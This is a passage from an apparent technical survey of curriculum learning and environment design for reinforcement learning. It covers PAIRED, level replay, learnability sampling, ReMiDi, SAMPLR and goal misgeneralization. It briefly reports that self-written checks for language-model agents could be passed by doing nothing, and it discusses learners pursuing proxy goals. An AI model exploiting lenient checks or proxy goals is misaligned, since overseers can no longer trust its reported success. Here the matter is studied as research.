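Alice can set only tasks it knows how to do. The theoretical argument assumes Alice can switch to any task that would earn it more reward, but real training changes Alice a little at a time, so some tasks may never come up. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also note that Alice's reward favours the single hardest task for Bob over a variety of hard tasks. This happened in their swimming worm experiment, where Alice developed a preferred direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. They suggested training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike, but did not try it.

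Plappert and colleagues had each player face past versions of the other in 20% of games, to make training more stable and prevent forgetting. Their Alice explored widely with blocks. It lifted several at once, and it also built a tower, which it steadied with a joint of the arm.

In *It Takes Four to Tango*, Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) object that early training still wastes many episodes on simple, repetitive goals. They separate goal-setting from Alice's movements. Two generators propose goals to two learners, and each generator is rewarded more when its learner outscores the other. The generators also get a bonus for variety, and they can bring back goals a learner has forgotten from a store of past goals. In simulated navigation, walking and object handling, the system did better on unfamiliar goals than asymmetric self-play with imitation. However, no agent has reached a goal before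 a generator proposes it, so goals are no longer guaranteed to be solvable. The generators have to infer what is feasible from the learners' scores, which is related to using a second agent in mazes.

### Demonstrations by language models

Recent systems apply the same rule to language models that use software tools. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) had a model explore an environment, such as a shop's order system, before writing a task. Each task needed an instruction, a program to check the result, an example solution that passed the check and three wrong answers that failed it. This was not adversarial training, because the task-writing model stayed fixed and was not rewarded when the learner failed.

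Only 9.5% of the proposed tasks came with a solution that passed the task's own check. Keeping only these removed many impossible tasks but also favoured checks that were too lenient, including some that a learner could pass by doing nothing. Requiring the wrong answers to fail removed this fault in a hand-inspected sample and left 5.2% of the proposals. Training on such tasks raised the average success rate of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 12.0% to 23.5% across four environments. A method that wrote tasks without exploring first and had the model judge its own success reached 12.9%.

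Many of the surviving tasks were still impossible because the instruction left something out. In one, the learner had to return one of the customer's latest orders, but the instruction didn't specify which. The example solution shows only that somebody who knows the intended order can pass the check. Bob did not have this problem because he saw the target state itself.

Two papers from October 2026 base their tasks more closely on what the generator did. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) writes tasks from the recorded results of exploratory runs, then has a model carry out each task from scratch to produce a clean demonstration. It collected 13,824 of these demonstrations for training, also without an adversary. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains a proposer with its own reward. The proposer explores, declares a task and completes it, and the system saves the resulting environment state as the solver's target.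 As with Alice and Bob, the verifier compares states, so the proposer can't introduce errors by writing a faulty checking program.

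## Mazes generated to maximise regret

In asymmetric self-play, the generator acts inside an environment that people have built. Dennis and colleagues instead trained a generator to build the environment itself, a maze. The generator can lay out walls that leave no way through, so they added a second agent to attempt each maze. They called the method PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the learner, and the antagonist is the added agent, which is similar to the learner. The generator and antagonist receive more reward when the antagonist does well in a maze and the protagonist does badly.

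### How PAIRED trains its three models

Each maze is a grid of 13 × 13 tiles inside a border wall. The generator places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. Both agents start from the same spot and see only a 5 × 5 patch of tiles. An agent that reaches the goal in M steps, out of a limit of T, scores 1 − 0.9·M/T, and one that runs out of time scores 0.

To estimate regret, PAIRED uses the antagonist's best run in place of the best achievable score:

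regret ≈ (antagonist's best score) − (protagonist's average score)

One round of training goes like this:

1. The generator builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The system computes the regret from their scores.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower the regret, and the antagonist and the generator to raise it.

In some experiments, the two agents trained on their ordinary maze scores instead of regret, because regret is a noisy reward for an agent that cannot see what the other is doing. The generator trained on regret in every experiment.

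With a limit of 250 steps, some made-up mazes would pay the generator as follows:

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average score | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both agents | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 25 steps, and only the antagonist succeeds | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 150 steps, and only the antagonist succeeds | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |

Like Alice in asymmetric self-play, the generator earns most from the easiest task that the learner cannot yet do.

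Taking the antagonist's best run can reward the generator even when neither agent is better than the other. If both agents solve a maze half the time and a success counts as 1, the best of four antagonist runs averages about 0.94 and the protagonist averages 0.5, so the generator earns about 0.44. In such cases the estimate behaves much like the difficulty reward. Dennis and colleagues found that this version of the estimate reduced noise and was better at rewarding mazes that were hard but solvable.

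### What the theory guarantees

The theory concerns policies, which are an agent's rules for choosing actions. Two examples adapted from the paper's appendix show why someone might want the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In both, a score of 75 or more is a success and 0 or less is a failure.

If policy A scores 0 in each of two mazes, and policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other, A has the better worst score, although it never succeeds. B is better when the policies are judged by their largest regret, which is 100 for A and 1 for B.

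In the second, one policy scores 75 in all five mazes. Each of its five rivals scores 100 in four mazes and 0 in the other, which is different for each rival. The rivals have a higher average score, 80, but each has a largest regret of 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy.

Dennis and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose that some policy succeeds in every solvable maze, and that the gap between the lowest successful score and the highest failing score is larger than the spread of scores among successes or among failures. Then the policy that minimises worst-case regret also succeeds in every solvable maze, because failing one gives a regret at least as large as the gap, and the first policy never has a regret that large.

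A second theorem connects this to training. It assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which none of the three models can gain by changing alone. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist could not gain by changing together. Under these assumptions, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. To prove this, the researchers treat the generator and the antagonist as a single player who picks both a maze and a way through it. That player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is a two-player zero-sum game and the standard minimax theorem gives the result.

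The theorem describes the end point and does not show that training will get there.

### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

In training, PAIRED's mazes began with few blocks and short routes, and grew more complex as the agents improved. The researchers compared PAIRED with random mazes and with a minimax generator, made by removing the antagonist and rewarding the generator for low protagonist scores. Protagonists trained with the minimax generator learned to solve routes only about as long as those trained on random mazes did. A minimax version with populations of agents and generators did no better.

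They then tested the protagonists on mazes that people had designed, without further training. All three methods coped with a simple layout of four rooms, but the harder tests separated them:

| Training mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten by each of five separately trained agents, so 18% means nine successes. PAIRED's agents clearly did best but still failed most of the time.

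A second experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. The generator could apply a twisting force to each joint, and the researchers raised its maximum strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. Once it had full strength, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator had the same strength but kept the task feasible, because its antagonist had to hop under the same forces. The robot trained with PAIRED also performed better when the researchers changed its mass and friction after training.

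### A blind spot that both agents share

The antagonist can show that a maze is solvable only by solving it. If neither agent can follow a corridor that first leads away from the goal, both score zero on any maze that requires this, and the generator gets no reward for building one. The antagonist could learn the skill only by practising on such mazes, which the generator is not rewarded for building.

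The second theorem excludes this situation by assuming that the generator and the antagonist could not gain by changing together. Training updates them separately, so nothing makes them change at the same time. Without that assumption, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the regret in the current maze cannot be above zero. If another maze had positive regret, the generator would switch to it.

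The protagonist can do as well as the antagonist without having learned anything. Suppose both agents stand still and the generator walls off the goal. This is an equilibrium, because the generator gains nothing by opening the wall if neither agent would move, and neither agent gains by learning to move while the goal is out of reach. Since both agents stand still, the protagonist matches the antagonist in every maze.

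Real agents begin by moving at random, which usually gets them out of such a trap, but one early design came close to it. Its generator went through the grid tile by tile and chose what to put on each. The longest routes the agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the final design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this generator, before training, built mostly impossible mazes, so the agents could not learn and the regret gave the generator nothing to learn from.

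The researchers also tried to strengthen the antagonist. In one variant, the antagonist was whichever agent was currently doing better, and in another it was the best member of a population. Both variants did better than minimax and random mazes on the hard tests but worse than standard PAIRED. Their explanation is that a generator cannot coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

### Why the generator is hard to train

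PAIRED works less well in practice than in theory. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the difficulty to the generator's learning problem. The generator places dozens of objects and then receives one number, with no indication of which placements mattered. The agents that determine this number also change during training. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the same loop in general terms, with the curriculum determining the learner's experience and the learner's behaviour determining the information used to build the next curriculum.

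Mediratta and colleagues found that the maze generator settled on a narrow range of designs before training ended, much as a GAN loses modes. They also found that its mazes became sparser and sparser when it could vary the number of blocks. As a remedy, they gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping a wide spread of choices.

The other failure appeared in a car-racing game in which the generator draws the track. Early on, the generator found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and the protagonist never caught up. After about two million steps, the tracks became much simpler. After five million, the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

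These tracks were solvable, simple and beyond the learner, so they met every condition that regret imposes. The generator had found a blind spot, but practising on it did not help because the protagonist rarely had a success to learn from. OpenAI's robot arm had the same problem when Bob did not imitate Alice. Mediratta and colleagues adopted OpenAI's solution by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist and, in some versions, the antagonist to imitate the protagonist.

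For one comparison they limited training mazes to 25 blocks and tested on 12 mazes designed to be difficult:

| Version of PAIRED | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 24% |
| With imitation of the antagonist | 18% |
| With an entropy bonus | 45% |
| With both | 59% |

Imitation alone made things worse, and it helped only when the generator also kept its mazes varied. In another maze experiment, with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation. In car racing, the best version combined the bonus with imitation in both directions. The entropy bonus is therefore more dependable than imitation, which is useful mainly when the protagonist has fallen behind.

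### Replaying random mazes

Many researchers avoided these difficulties by not training a generator. In prioritised level replay, a method from 2021, a simple program produces random mazes, or "levels", and the learner tries them. A formula scores each level by its estimated regret. The system stores the highest-scoring levels and chooses training levels from the store based on their scores and how long ago it last used them. A "robust" version updates the learner only on levels from the store. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels.

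In Mediratta and colleagues' test on 12 mazes, robust replay solved 64% and the improved PAIRED solved 59%, a difference within the margin of error. In car racing, the improved PAIRED clearly beat robust replay.

Replay has no antagonist, so it must estimate regret another way. The two usual formulas use the learner's own prediction, V, of the reward it will go on to collect. The learner updates this prediction at every step of a run.

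- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the best score the learner has ever achieved on the level, subtracts V at each step, and averages the results.
- Positive value loss measures, at each step, how much better the rest of the run turned out than V had predicted. It counts disappointments as zero and averages the results.

Both formulas favour levels that the learner can solve. If the learner never reaches the goal, its best result is zero and its results rarely exceed its predictions. But a mastered level can still score well if the learner's prediction is too low. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the learner always succeeds but predicts only 0.6. Maximum Monte Carlo then gives the level 0.4, almost as much as the 0.5 it gives to a level that the learner solves half the time and predicts correctly.

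Rutherford and colleagues tested two estimates of regret in their robot-navigation task, where the robot senses its surroundings only through laser distance readings and so cannot predict well how it will do. They took a learner trained by replay and collected 2,500 random layouts, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores were so scattered that layouts the learner had mastered ranked alongside useful ones.

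### Choosing levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues therefore dropped the predictions and measured the success rate, s, directly. By default, their system generates 5,000 random levels, runs the learner on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, s(1 − s). For the next 50 updates, half the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. The system then builds a fresh set. This takes many extra runs, but their simulator was fast enough to keep the total time reasonable.

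Rutherford and colleagues also changed the test. Earlier work used a handful of mazes designed by people, which may be a poor guide to the levels where a particular learner is weakest. They generated 10,000 random, solvable levels and ran each learner ten times on every one. They then ran each learner again on the levels where it had done worst, because some poor results over ten attempts are only bad luck.

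In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar averages over the 10,000 levels, but sampling by learnability did better on the worst levels. In standard mazes, most methods were about equal on the human-designed tests, but learnability sampling was again well ahead in the worst cases. Evaluating only averages or a few chosen mazes would have missed most of the improvement.

A further experiment tested whether regret itself was at fault. When all levels are solvable, regret on a pass-or-fail task is close to 1 − s, so the researchers could calculate it almost exactly. Selecting levels by this score worked as well as selecting them by learnability. When unsolvable levels were included, the score performed poorly because impossible layouts scored highest. Since 1 − s is also the minimax reward, a reliable solvability check was enough to make minimax a good objective in this task.

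Others have since adopted the idea. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists regret and success rate as the two common measures for scoring levels, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings.

Learnability sampling in this form applies only to predictable environments where an attempt either succeeds or fails. It also depends on random generation to produce useful levels.

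### Mazes with a key and a door

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) started from that dependence in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They added a key and a locked door to the standard mazes. In most random layouts, the agent can treat the door as a wall and walk round it. Only the few layouts that block every other route teach the agent to fetch the key and unlock the door.

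The paper's first contribution is a new regret score, Maximised Negative Advantage, which is meant to detect runs that went worse than they could have. Suppose the learner picks up the key, its predicted score rises to 0.8, and it then gets lost and scores 0. If the prediction was right, the learner could still have scored 0.8, so the regret was at least 0.8. The full formula makes this comparison over stretches of different lengths and averages the results along the run.

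An overconfident prediction can give an impossible maze a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the learner has never solved. Mazes in the learner's total blind spots therefore score zero too, as they do under the difficulty reward.

The second contribution makes the generator easier to train by having it build each part of the maze only when the learner is about to see it. The system can then link each group of placements to what happened in the next few steps, so the generator no longer has to learn from one number at the end. The generator also wastes no effort on corners that the learner never visits, and the learner's varied routes make the mazes more varied.

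In the key-and-door mazes, replay with either of the older scores did extremely badly, and learnability sampling also did poorly. Replay with the new score did much better, and the trained generator with the new score did best. Replay drew on the same kind of random mazes with every score, so the choice of score accounts for much of the difference. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability fell short because it depends only on whether a run succeeded, not on what happened during it.

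The generator's lead grew when the training mazes were larger, at 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 tiles, where useful random layouts are even rarer. In ordinary mazes without keys, it only matched replay, and it was behind early in training. The generator also takes about four times as long to train. That extra training time is therefore worthwhile when random generation rarely produces useful levels. Otherwise, replay is the better choice.

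Another approach is to give the generator more information about the learner. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) summarise the learner's abilities by its performance on a set of test environments and pass this summary to the generator. They also train the generator partly on synthetic data, and report better results than rival methods with fewer rounds of interaction between the generator and the learner.

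### Regret that no amount of practice can reduce

Better regret estimates expose another weakness, which *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a T-shaped maze. The agent walks up a corridor and must turn left or right without seeing which end has the goal. It scores 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one.

The best it can do is guess, which gives an average score of 0. But each maze has its goal in a fixed place, so an agent that knew the place would score 1. The regret is therefore 1, however long the agent practises. (The coin toss discussed earlier had no regret, because its result was not settled in advance.)

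Suppose the generator can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret builds only T-mazes. The agent learns to guess, its worst-case regret reaches the lowest possible value of 1, and training stalls. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze is obviously better than one that only guesses, but both have a worst-case regret of 1, so they rank equally under the theory.

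Learnability can have the same problem, as it did with the coin toss, because an agent that guesses succeeds half the time in each T-maze.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in several stages:

1. Train on the highest-regret levels in the usual way until progress stops. In practice, the researchers simply allow a fixed number of steps.
2. Set those levels aside and start a new store. Reject any level that would look exactly the same to the agent as one already set aside.
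3. Train on the new store, but update the agent only in situations that could not have come up in the earlier levels. This should preserve what it learned from them.
4. Repeat, typically for about four stages in all.

In the example, the first stage covers the T-mazes. They all look alike, so the second stage excludes them and the agent trains on ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that, in the ideal version, the extra stages never raise the worst-case regret, either overall or among the levels still to be covered.

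In a comparison that used exact regret for both methods, robust replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes when they were available and did badly on ordinary mazes, whereas ReMiDi learned to solve the ordinary mazes. The same pattern appeared when the generator could blindfold the agent.

A third game had 64 levers, one of them correct. The generator could show or hide the answer, and hiding it made the stakes ten times higher. When the answer was hidden, both agents chose correctly about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate. When it was visible, ReMiDi's agent chose correctly every time, but the agent trained by replay failed because it had hardly ever seen such a level. Four simulated walking robots showed a similar gap. The generator could replace the walking task with one that demanded a particular action without revealing which. Replay concentrated on that guessing task, and its four-legged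 robot scored −50, compared with 257 under ReMiDi.

The researchers designed these tests to have regret that practice cannot reduce, and they say the problem has been minor in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual regret scores are too inaccurate to reliably pick out levels with this kind of regret. More accurate scores would make the problem worse. ReMiDi also requires working out which situations could have come up in earlier levels. The researchers could calculate this in their small environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere. A related problem arises when the generator changes the frequency of a hidden condition, such as ice on a road.

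### A teacher rewarded for failures

A minimax method can work well, even though much effort has gone into escaping minimax. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025), from Peking University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, gives a teacher a reward equal to the negative of the learner's score. The teacher uses the learner's recent results to set the probability of each task, so tasks that the learner fails become more common and mastered tasks become rarer.

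The HAP method avoids impossible tasks by having the teacher choose from a list that people have written, so the teacher cannot create a maze with the goal walled off. The teacher can still choose a task too early. One list has six tasks, ranging from crossing an empty room to collecting every object in a set of rooms.

Choosing too early can still ruin training, and the researchers report that some runs collapsed because of the teacher's choices. They added three safeguards:

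- a warm-up period in which the learner tries every task without the teacher
- an entropy bonus that keeps the teacher from concentrating on a few tasks
- a minimum probability for each task, so that the learner does not forget what it has mastered

The minimum probability mattered most. Without it, only three runs in ten learned the easy tasks and one in ten learned the middle ones. Removing the entropy bonus cut the average success rate from 52.7% to 46.7%, with the largest relative loss on hard tasks. Removing the warm-up made almost no difference to the final result, though it slowed learning.

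The appendix also describes a rule that gives the teacher a reward of zero when the learner never succeeds. This does little to discourage tasks the learner always fails, because the teacher's reward is never above zero.

The results compare HAP with the same type of learner trained without a teacher (PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and with DreamerV3, a stronger method that learns a model of its environment. The figures are average success rates over easy, middle and hard tasks:

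| Environment | PPO alone | DreamerV3 | HAP | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, a set of grid worlds | 36.7% | 49.3% | 52.7% | 74.7% |
| CRAFT, a crafting game | 42.6% | 51.6% | 56.2% | 80.2% |
| Crafter, an open-world survival game | 69.3% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 85.0% |

The gains over PPO are large in the first two environments and small in the third. For the Crafter comparison, the researchers removed the need to survive. In the original game, HAP scored 14.3% on the standard measure, about the same as DreamerV3's 14.5%. The researchers did not compare HAP with PAIRED or level replay.

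The curriculum was also tested on people. Thirty volunteers learned a disguised version of Minigrid with either no tutorial, lessons designed by experts, or lessons that HAP chose based on their results. The two groups with lessons learned at similar rates and reached similar final scores.

HAP's good results are therefore consistent with the case against minimax generators. In PAIRED, the antagonist has to discover which mazes are solvable, whereas the people who wrote HAP's task list had already made sure its tasks were solvable. The tests also used tasks from that list, so the teacher could not move away from the target distribution. The minimum probabilities kept every task on the list in training.

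## Driving on hidden ice when the generator changes how common it is

A generator can keep every kind of problem in training and still mislead the learner by changing how often each kind comes up. Suppose a self-driving car trains on simulated roads, some of which have black ice that it cannot see. Every road is valid, and a careful driver could complete all of them. But if the generator puts ice on half the roads, the car may do best in training by crawling everywhere, and it will still crawl on real roads, where ice is rare.

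Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. "Covariate shift" is an older term for a difference between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it meets later, and here the generator causes that difference. Dennis had devised PAIRED and Jiang had worked on level replay, but they call the robustness guarantees of those methods "misleading". A policy can have the smallest possible worst-case regret and still not be the best one for the conditions it will meet.

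### When a change in frequency matters

The learner has to act on what it has observed so far, its history h. Let f be a hidden fact, such as whether the road is icy. From this point on, a policy's expected score is

V(h) = Σ P(f | h) · V(h, f)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f, and V(h, f) is the score the policy would get if f were true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each f:

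P(f | h) = P(f) · P(h | f) / P(h)

The generator controls P(f), how common each fact is. It doesn't affect P(h | f), the chance of seeing this history if f is true, because that depends on how roads and cars behave.

Suppose one real road in 50 is icy, and the steering feels loose on 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. When the steering feels loose on a real road, the chance of ice is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. If the generator makes half the roads icy, that chance rises to 90%. A car trained on those roads will brake hard when the steering feels loose, even though most real roads where this happens are dry.

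If the steering never felt loose on a dry road, loose steering would always mean ice in both cases, and the extra icy roads would do no harm. Jiang and colleagues generalise this. Changing the frequencies leaves the best policy unchanged if the learner can infer the hidden fact from its history and the generator includes every case that occurs in reality. The second condition matters because a learner that was never trained on ice would not have learned how to drive on it, even if the clue were clear.

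A fact can be hidden because it is random or because finding it out takes too much time or effort. For example, a driver could stop every few metres to test the road surface, but the trip would take far too long.

The argument applies only to the best possible policy, and a learner that falls short of it may suffer even when both conditions hold. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* points out that the learner's predictions of its own future reward have to keep up with changes in both the mix of problems and its own behaviour. A learner may also fail to work out a fact that it could infer from what it observes. In the earlier code-review example, an ideal reviewer could tell from each program whether it contained a fault, so the surplus of faulty programs in training would not matter. A reviewer that is often unsure will probably lean towards "faulty", because that was usually right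 in training.

### Choosing between an apple and a banana

Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea in a game where the learner must eat either an apple or a banana. Only one of them is right in each level, and nothing in the level shows which. The apple pays 3 points when it is right, the banana pays 10, and the wrong fruit pays nothing. In the real distribution, the apple is right 70% of the time. The average scores are easy to work out, here with a made-up second row in which the generator has raised the apple's share to 90%:

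| How often the apple is right | Always eat the apple | Always eat the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in reality | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 90%, as set by the generator | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The banana is the better choice in reality, although it is usually wrong. A learner trained with the apple right 90% of the time would learn to eat the apple, and would average 2.1 in use instead of 3.0. The two choices have the same average reward when the apple is right 10/13 of the time, about 77%, so a fairly small rise from 70% reverses the best choice.

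A generator that maximises regret is rewarded for repeatedly changing this share. If the learner always eats the banana, its regret is 3 in apple levels and 0 in banana levels, so apple levels score higher. Once apple levels dominate training and the learner switches to apples, its regret is 10 in banana levels and 0 in apple levels, so the generator can increase regret by switching to banana levels.

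In the experiment, the learner first had to reach the fruit, passing through as many as eight rooms. Each locked door opened after a random number of kicks, and if the learner kicked a wall by mistake, that reduced its health. The researchers compared three ways of choosing levels over 200 million steps of training.

Random sampling kept the apple's share at 70% but did not introduce the longer levels gradually, and the learner's average score levelled off at around 1.0. Robust level replay did worst. The share of apple levels swung widely during training, and the learner never settled on the banana. In the third method, replay chose the rooms, but the researchers redrew the right fruit each time, with a 70% chance of apple. The learner then practised on more and more rooms, solved more complex layouts in the final test, and ate the banana whenever it reached the fruit.

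They repeated the test with the apple right 50% and 30% of the time. The uncorrected method did less damage in these tests because the generator had to change that share much more to make the apple the better choice.

### Fictitious transitions

Redrawing the hidden fact, which the researchers call naive grounding, was enough in the fruit game because the fruit mattered only at the last step, but ice affects the whole drive. If ice always appears at its real frequency, the car gets almost no practice at handling skids, and the generator can no longer provide more. Ideally, the car would encounter ice often in training without learning to expect it.

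SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR (PLR is prioritised level replay), does this by using two simulators. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that follows. SAMPLR replaces each transition with a fictitious one:

1. Replay picks a stored track with a high regret score, which may be unusually icy, and the car drives on it in the main simulator.
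2. At each step, the second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion.
3. The second simulator redraws the ice on all the track the car has not yet visited. It uses the real frequencies, updated for the ice the car has met so far.
4. The car's next action plays out in the second simulator, and the learner trains on the reward and the new situation that result.
5. The drive continues on the original track, and the process repeats.

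The generator can therefore still choose the situations the car gets into, such as sliding sideways towards a bend, while the real frequencies determine what the car learns to expect next.

The updating in step 3 is simple in the racing experiment. Each track is made of tiles and has its own ice rate, which the researchers drew from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, so before the car moves, the chance of ice on any tile is 1/16, or about 6%. After n tiles, k of them icy, the chance for each remaining tile is (1 + k)/(16 + n). If 8 of the first 20 tiles were icy, the chance rises to 9/36, or 25%. The car should then drive more carefully, because a real road that has been icy so far is likely to have more ice ahead.

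Jiang and colleagues proved that SAMPLR has a stronger guarantee than ordinary training on the real distribution. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is close to the best on average but terrible in rare conditions. If one road in 1,000 is very icy and the policy loses 500 points there, its average falls by only half a point. At equilibrium, a learner trained with SAMPLR does nearly as well as possible in every environment that can occur, however rare, given what it has observed and how common each condition really is. As with PAIRED's guarantee, training may not reach that equilibrium.

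The method needs a simulator that can jump to any given state, which many simulators can do, and it needs the real frequencies. In a game of chance, the rules give these frequencies, and elsewhere people can estimate them from data. Any error in the estimate carries over to the learner. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a system trained on an estimated mix of users. If the estimate over-represents some groups, the corrected policy will favour them.

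### Racing on ice

In the main experiment, the learner drove a simulated car round a track as fast as it could. It saw the track from above, but not the ice. An icy tile has no friction, so the car cannot speed up or brake on it. Just over half of the tracks in the real distribution have ice on fewer than 5% of their tiles, and only about one in 2,000 has ice on more than 40%.

Each learner trained for 5 million steps on randomly shaped tracks and then drove longer and more complex Formula 1 circuits, without further training. The table gives the average scores over ten training runs:

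| Ice on the test circuits | Random sampling | Uncorrected replay | Replay with redrawn ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On realistic ice, uncorrected replay scored 73 points less than SAMPLR, a gap well outside the margin of error. It also scored 38 points less than random sampling, but that difference is less certain because its standard error is about 31. Replay usually beats random sampling easily on these circuits. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that, without ice, robust replay scored 534 and random sampling 341. The two experiments used different training settings, so their scores are not comparable, but hidden ice at least eliminated replay's large lead over random sampling.

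Redrawing the ice worked as well as SAMPLR under realistic conditions. SAMPLR was ahead on icier circuits, and at 40% ice its score of 195 was about twice that of the next best method. The other three scores at 40% are too noisy to rank. At 60% and above, every method did badly, though SAMPLR was still significantly ahead.

The researchers tested SAMPLR under nearly ideal conditions, giving it the exact frequencies and a perfect second simulator. Without these, it would have to learn a model of the environment, and the model's errors would affect the learner's training. Each training run also took 42 hours, compared with about 24 for the other methods.

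### Why the generator showed too little ice

In this experiment, the car met less ice per tile under uncorrected replay than under random sampling. This is the opposite of the obvious worry about an adversarial generator, which is that it will cover the roads in ice and produce a timid driver.

According to Jiang and colleagues, this probably happens because regret is measured in points and a dry track has more points to lose. Suppose the best possible score on a dry track is 800 and the learner scores 500, so its regret is 300. On an icy track where the best possible score is 100, the learner could score −50 and its regret would be only 150. The dry track gets into the store ahead of the icy one, although the learner drives much worse on ice.

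The formula used to estimate regret may have added to the effect. The researchers used positive value loss, which counts only results that beat the learner's predictions. Because the learner cannot see the ice, its predictions at the start are an average over dry and icy tracks. Results on dry tracks will tend to be above that average and results on icy tracks below it, so the formula should give dry tracks higher regret estimates even when the learner has nothing left to learn there.

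Uncorrected replay came last at every ice rate in the table. That fits a car with too little practice on ice better than an overcautious one, because an overcautious car should have done relatively well on the iciest circuits. Anyone who guessed that the shift had made ice too common, and removed some from training to correct it, would have made the car worse.

### Rare mazes that expose the wrong goal

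Changing the frequencies can also be what a learner needs, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a learner stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

The paper's main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so a mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. Running to the corner is a proxy goal. The two goals lead to different behavior only in the rare mazes with cheese somewhere else, which the paper calls distinguishing levels.

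The first theorem shows how ordinary training can go wrong. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy whose average score is within ε of the best. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so if these levels make up a share α of training, it loses at most α on average. Training may therefore stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. In use, distinguishing levels may make up a much larger share, β. If the policy loses more than C in each, it loses more than β · C on average. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy can be within 0.01 of the best in training but more than 0.45 short of it in use. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to stop at such a policy.

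The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average score in use, whatever the mix of levels. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is best, with zero regret, in every maze. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, so its average regret over any mix of mazes is also at most ε. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best average score for every possible mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

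A regret-maximising generator should therefore expose a mouse that ignores the cheese. Such a mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the generator increases regret by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. The first was the corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce, so collecting them eagerly helped, but it wasted time in the rare levels with ten keys and only three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the mice only on those levels.

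With random sampling, the mouse pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods, robust replay and ACCEL (which also edits stored levels), generally raised the share of distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them produced mice that went for the cheese even when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

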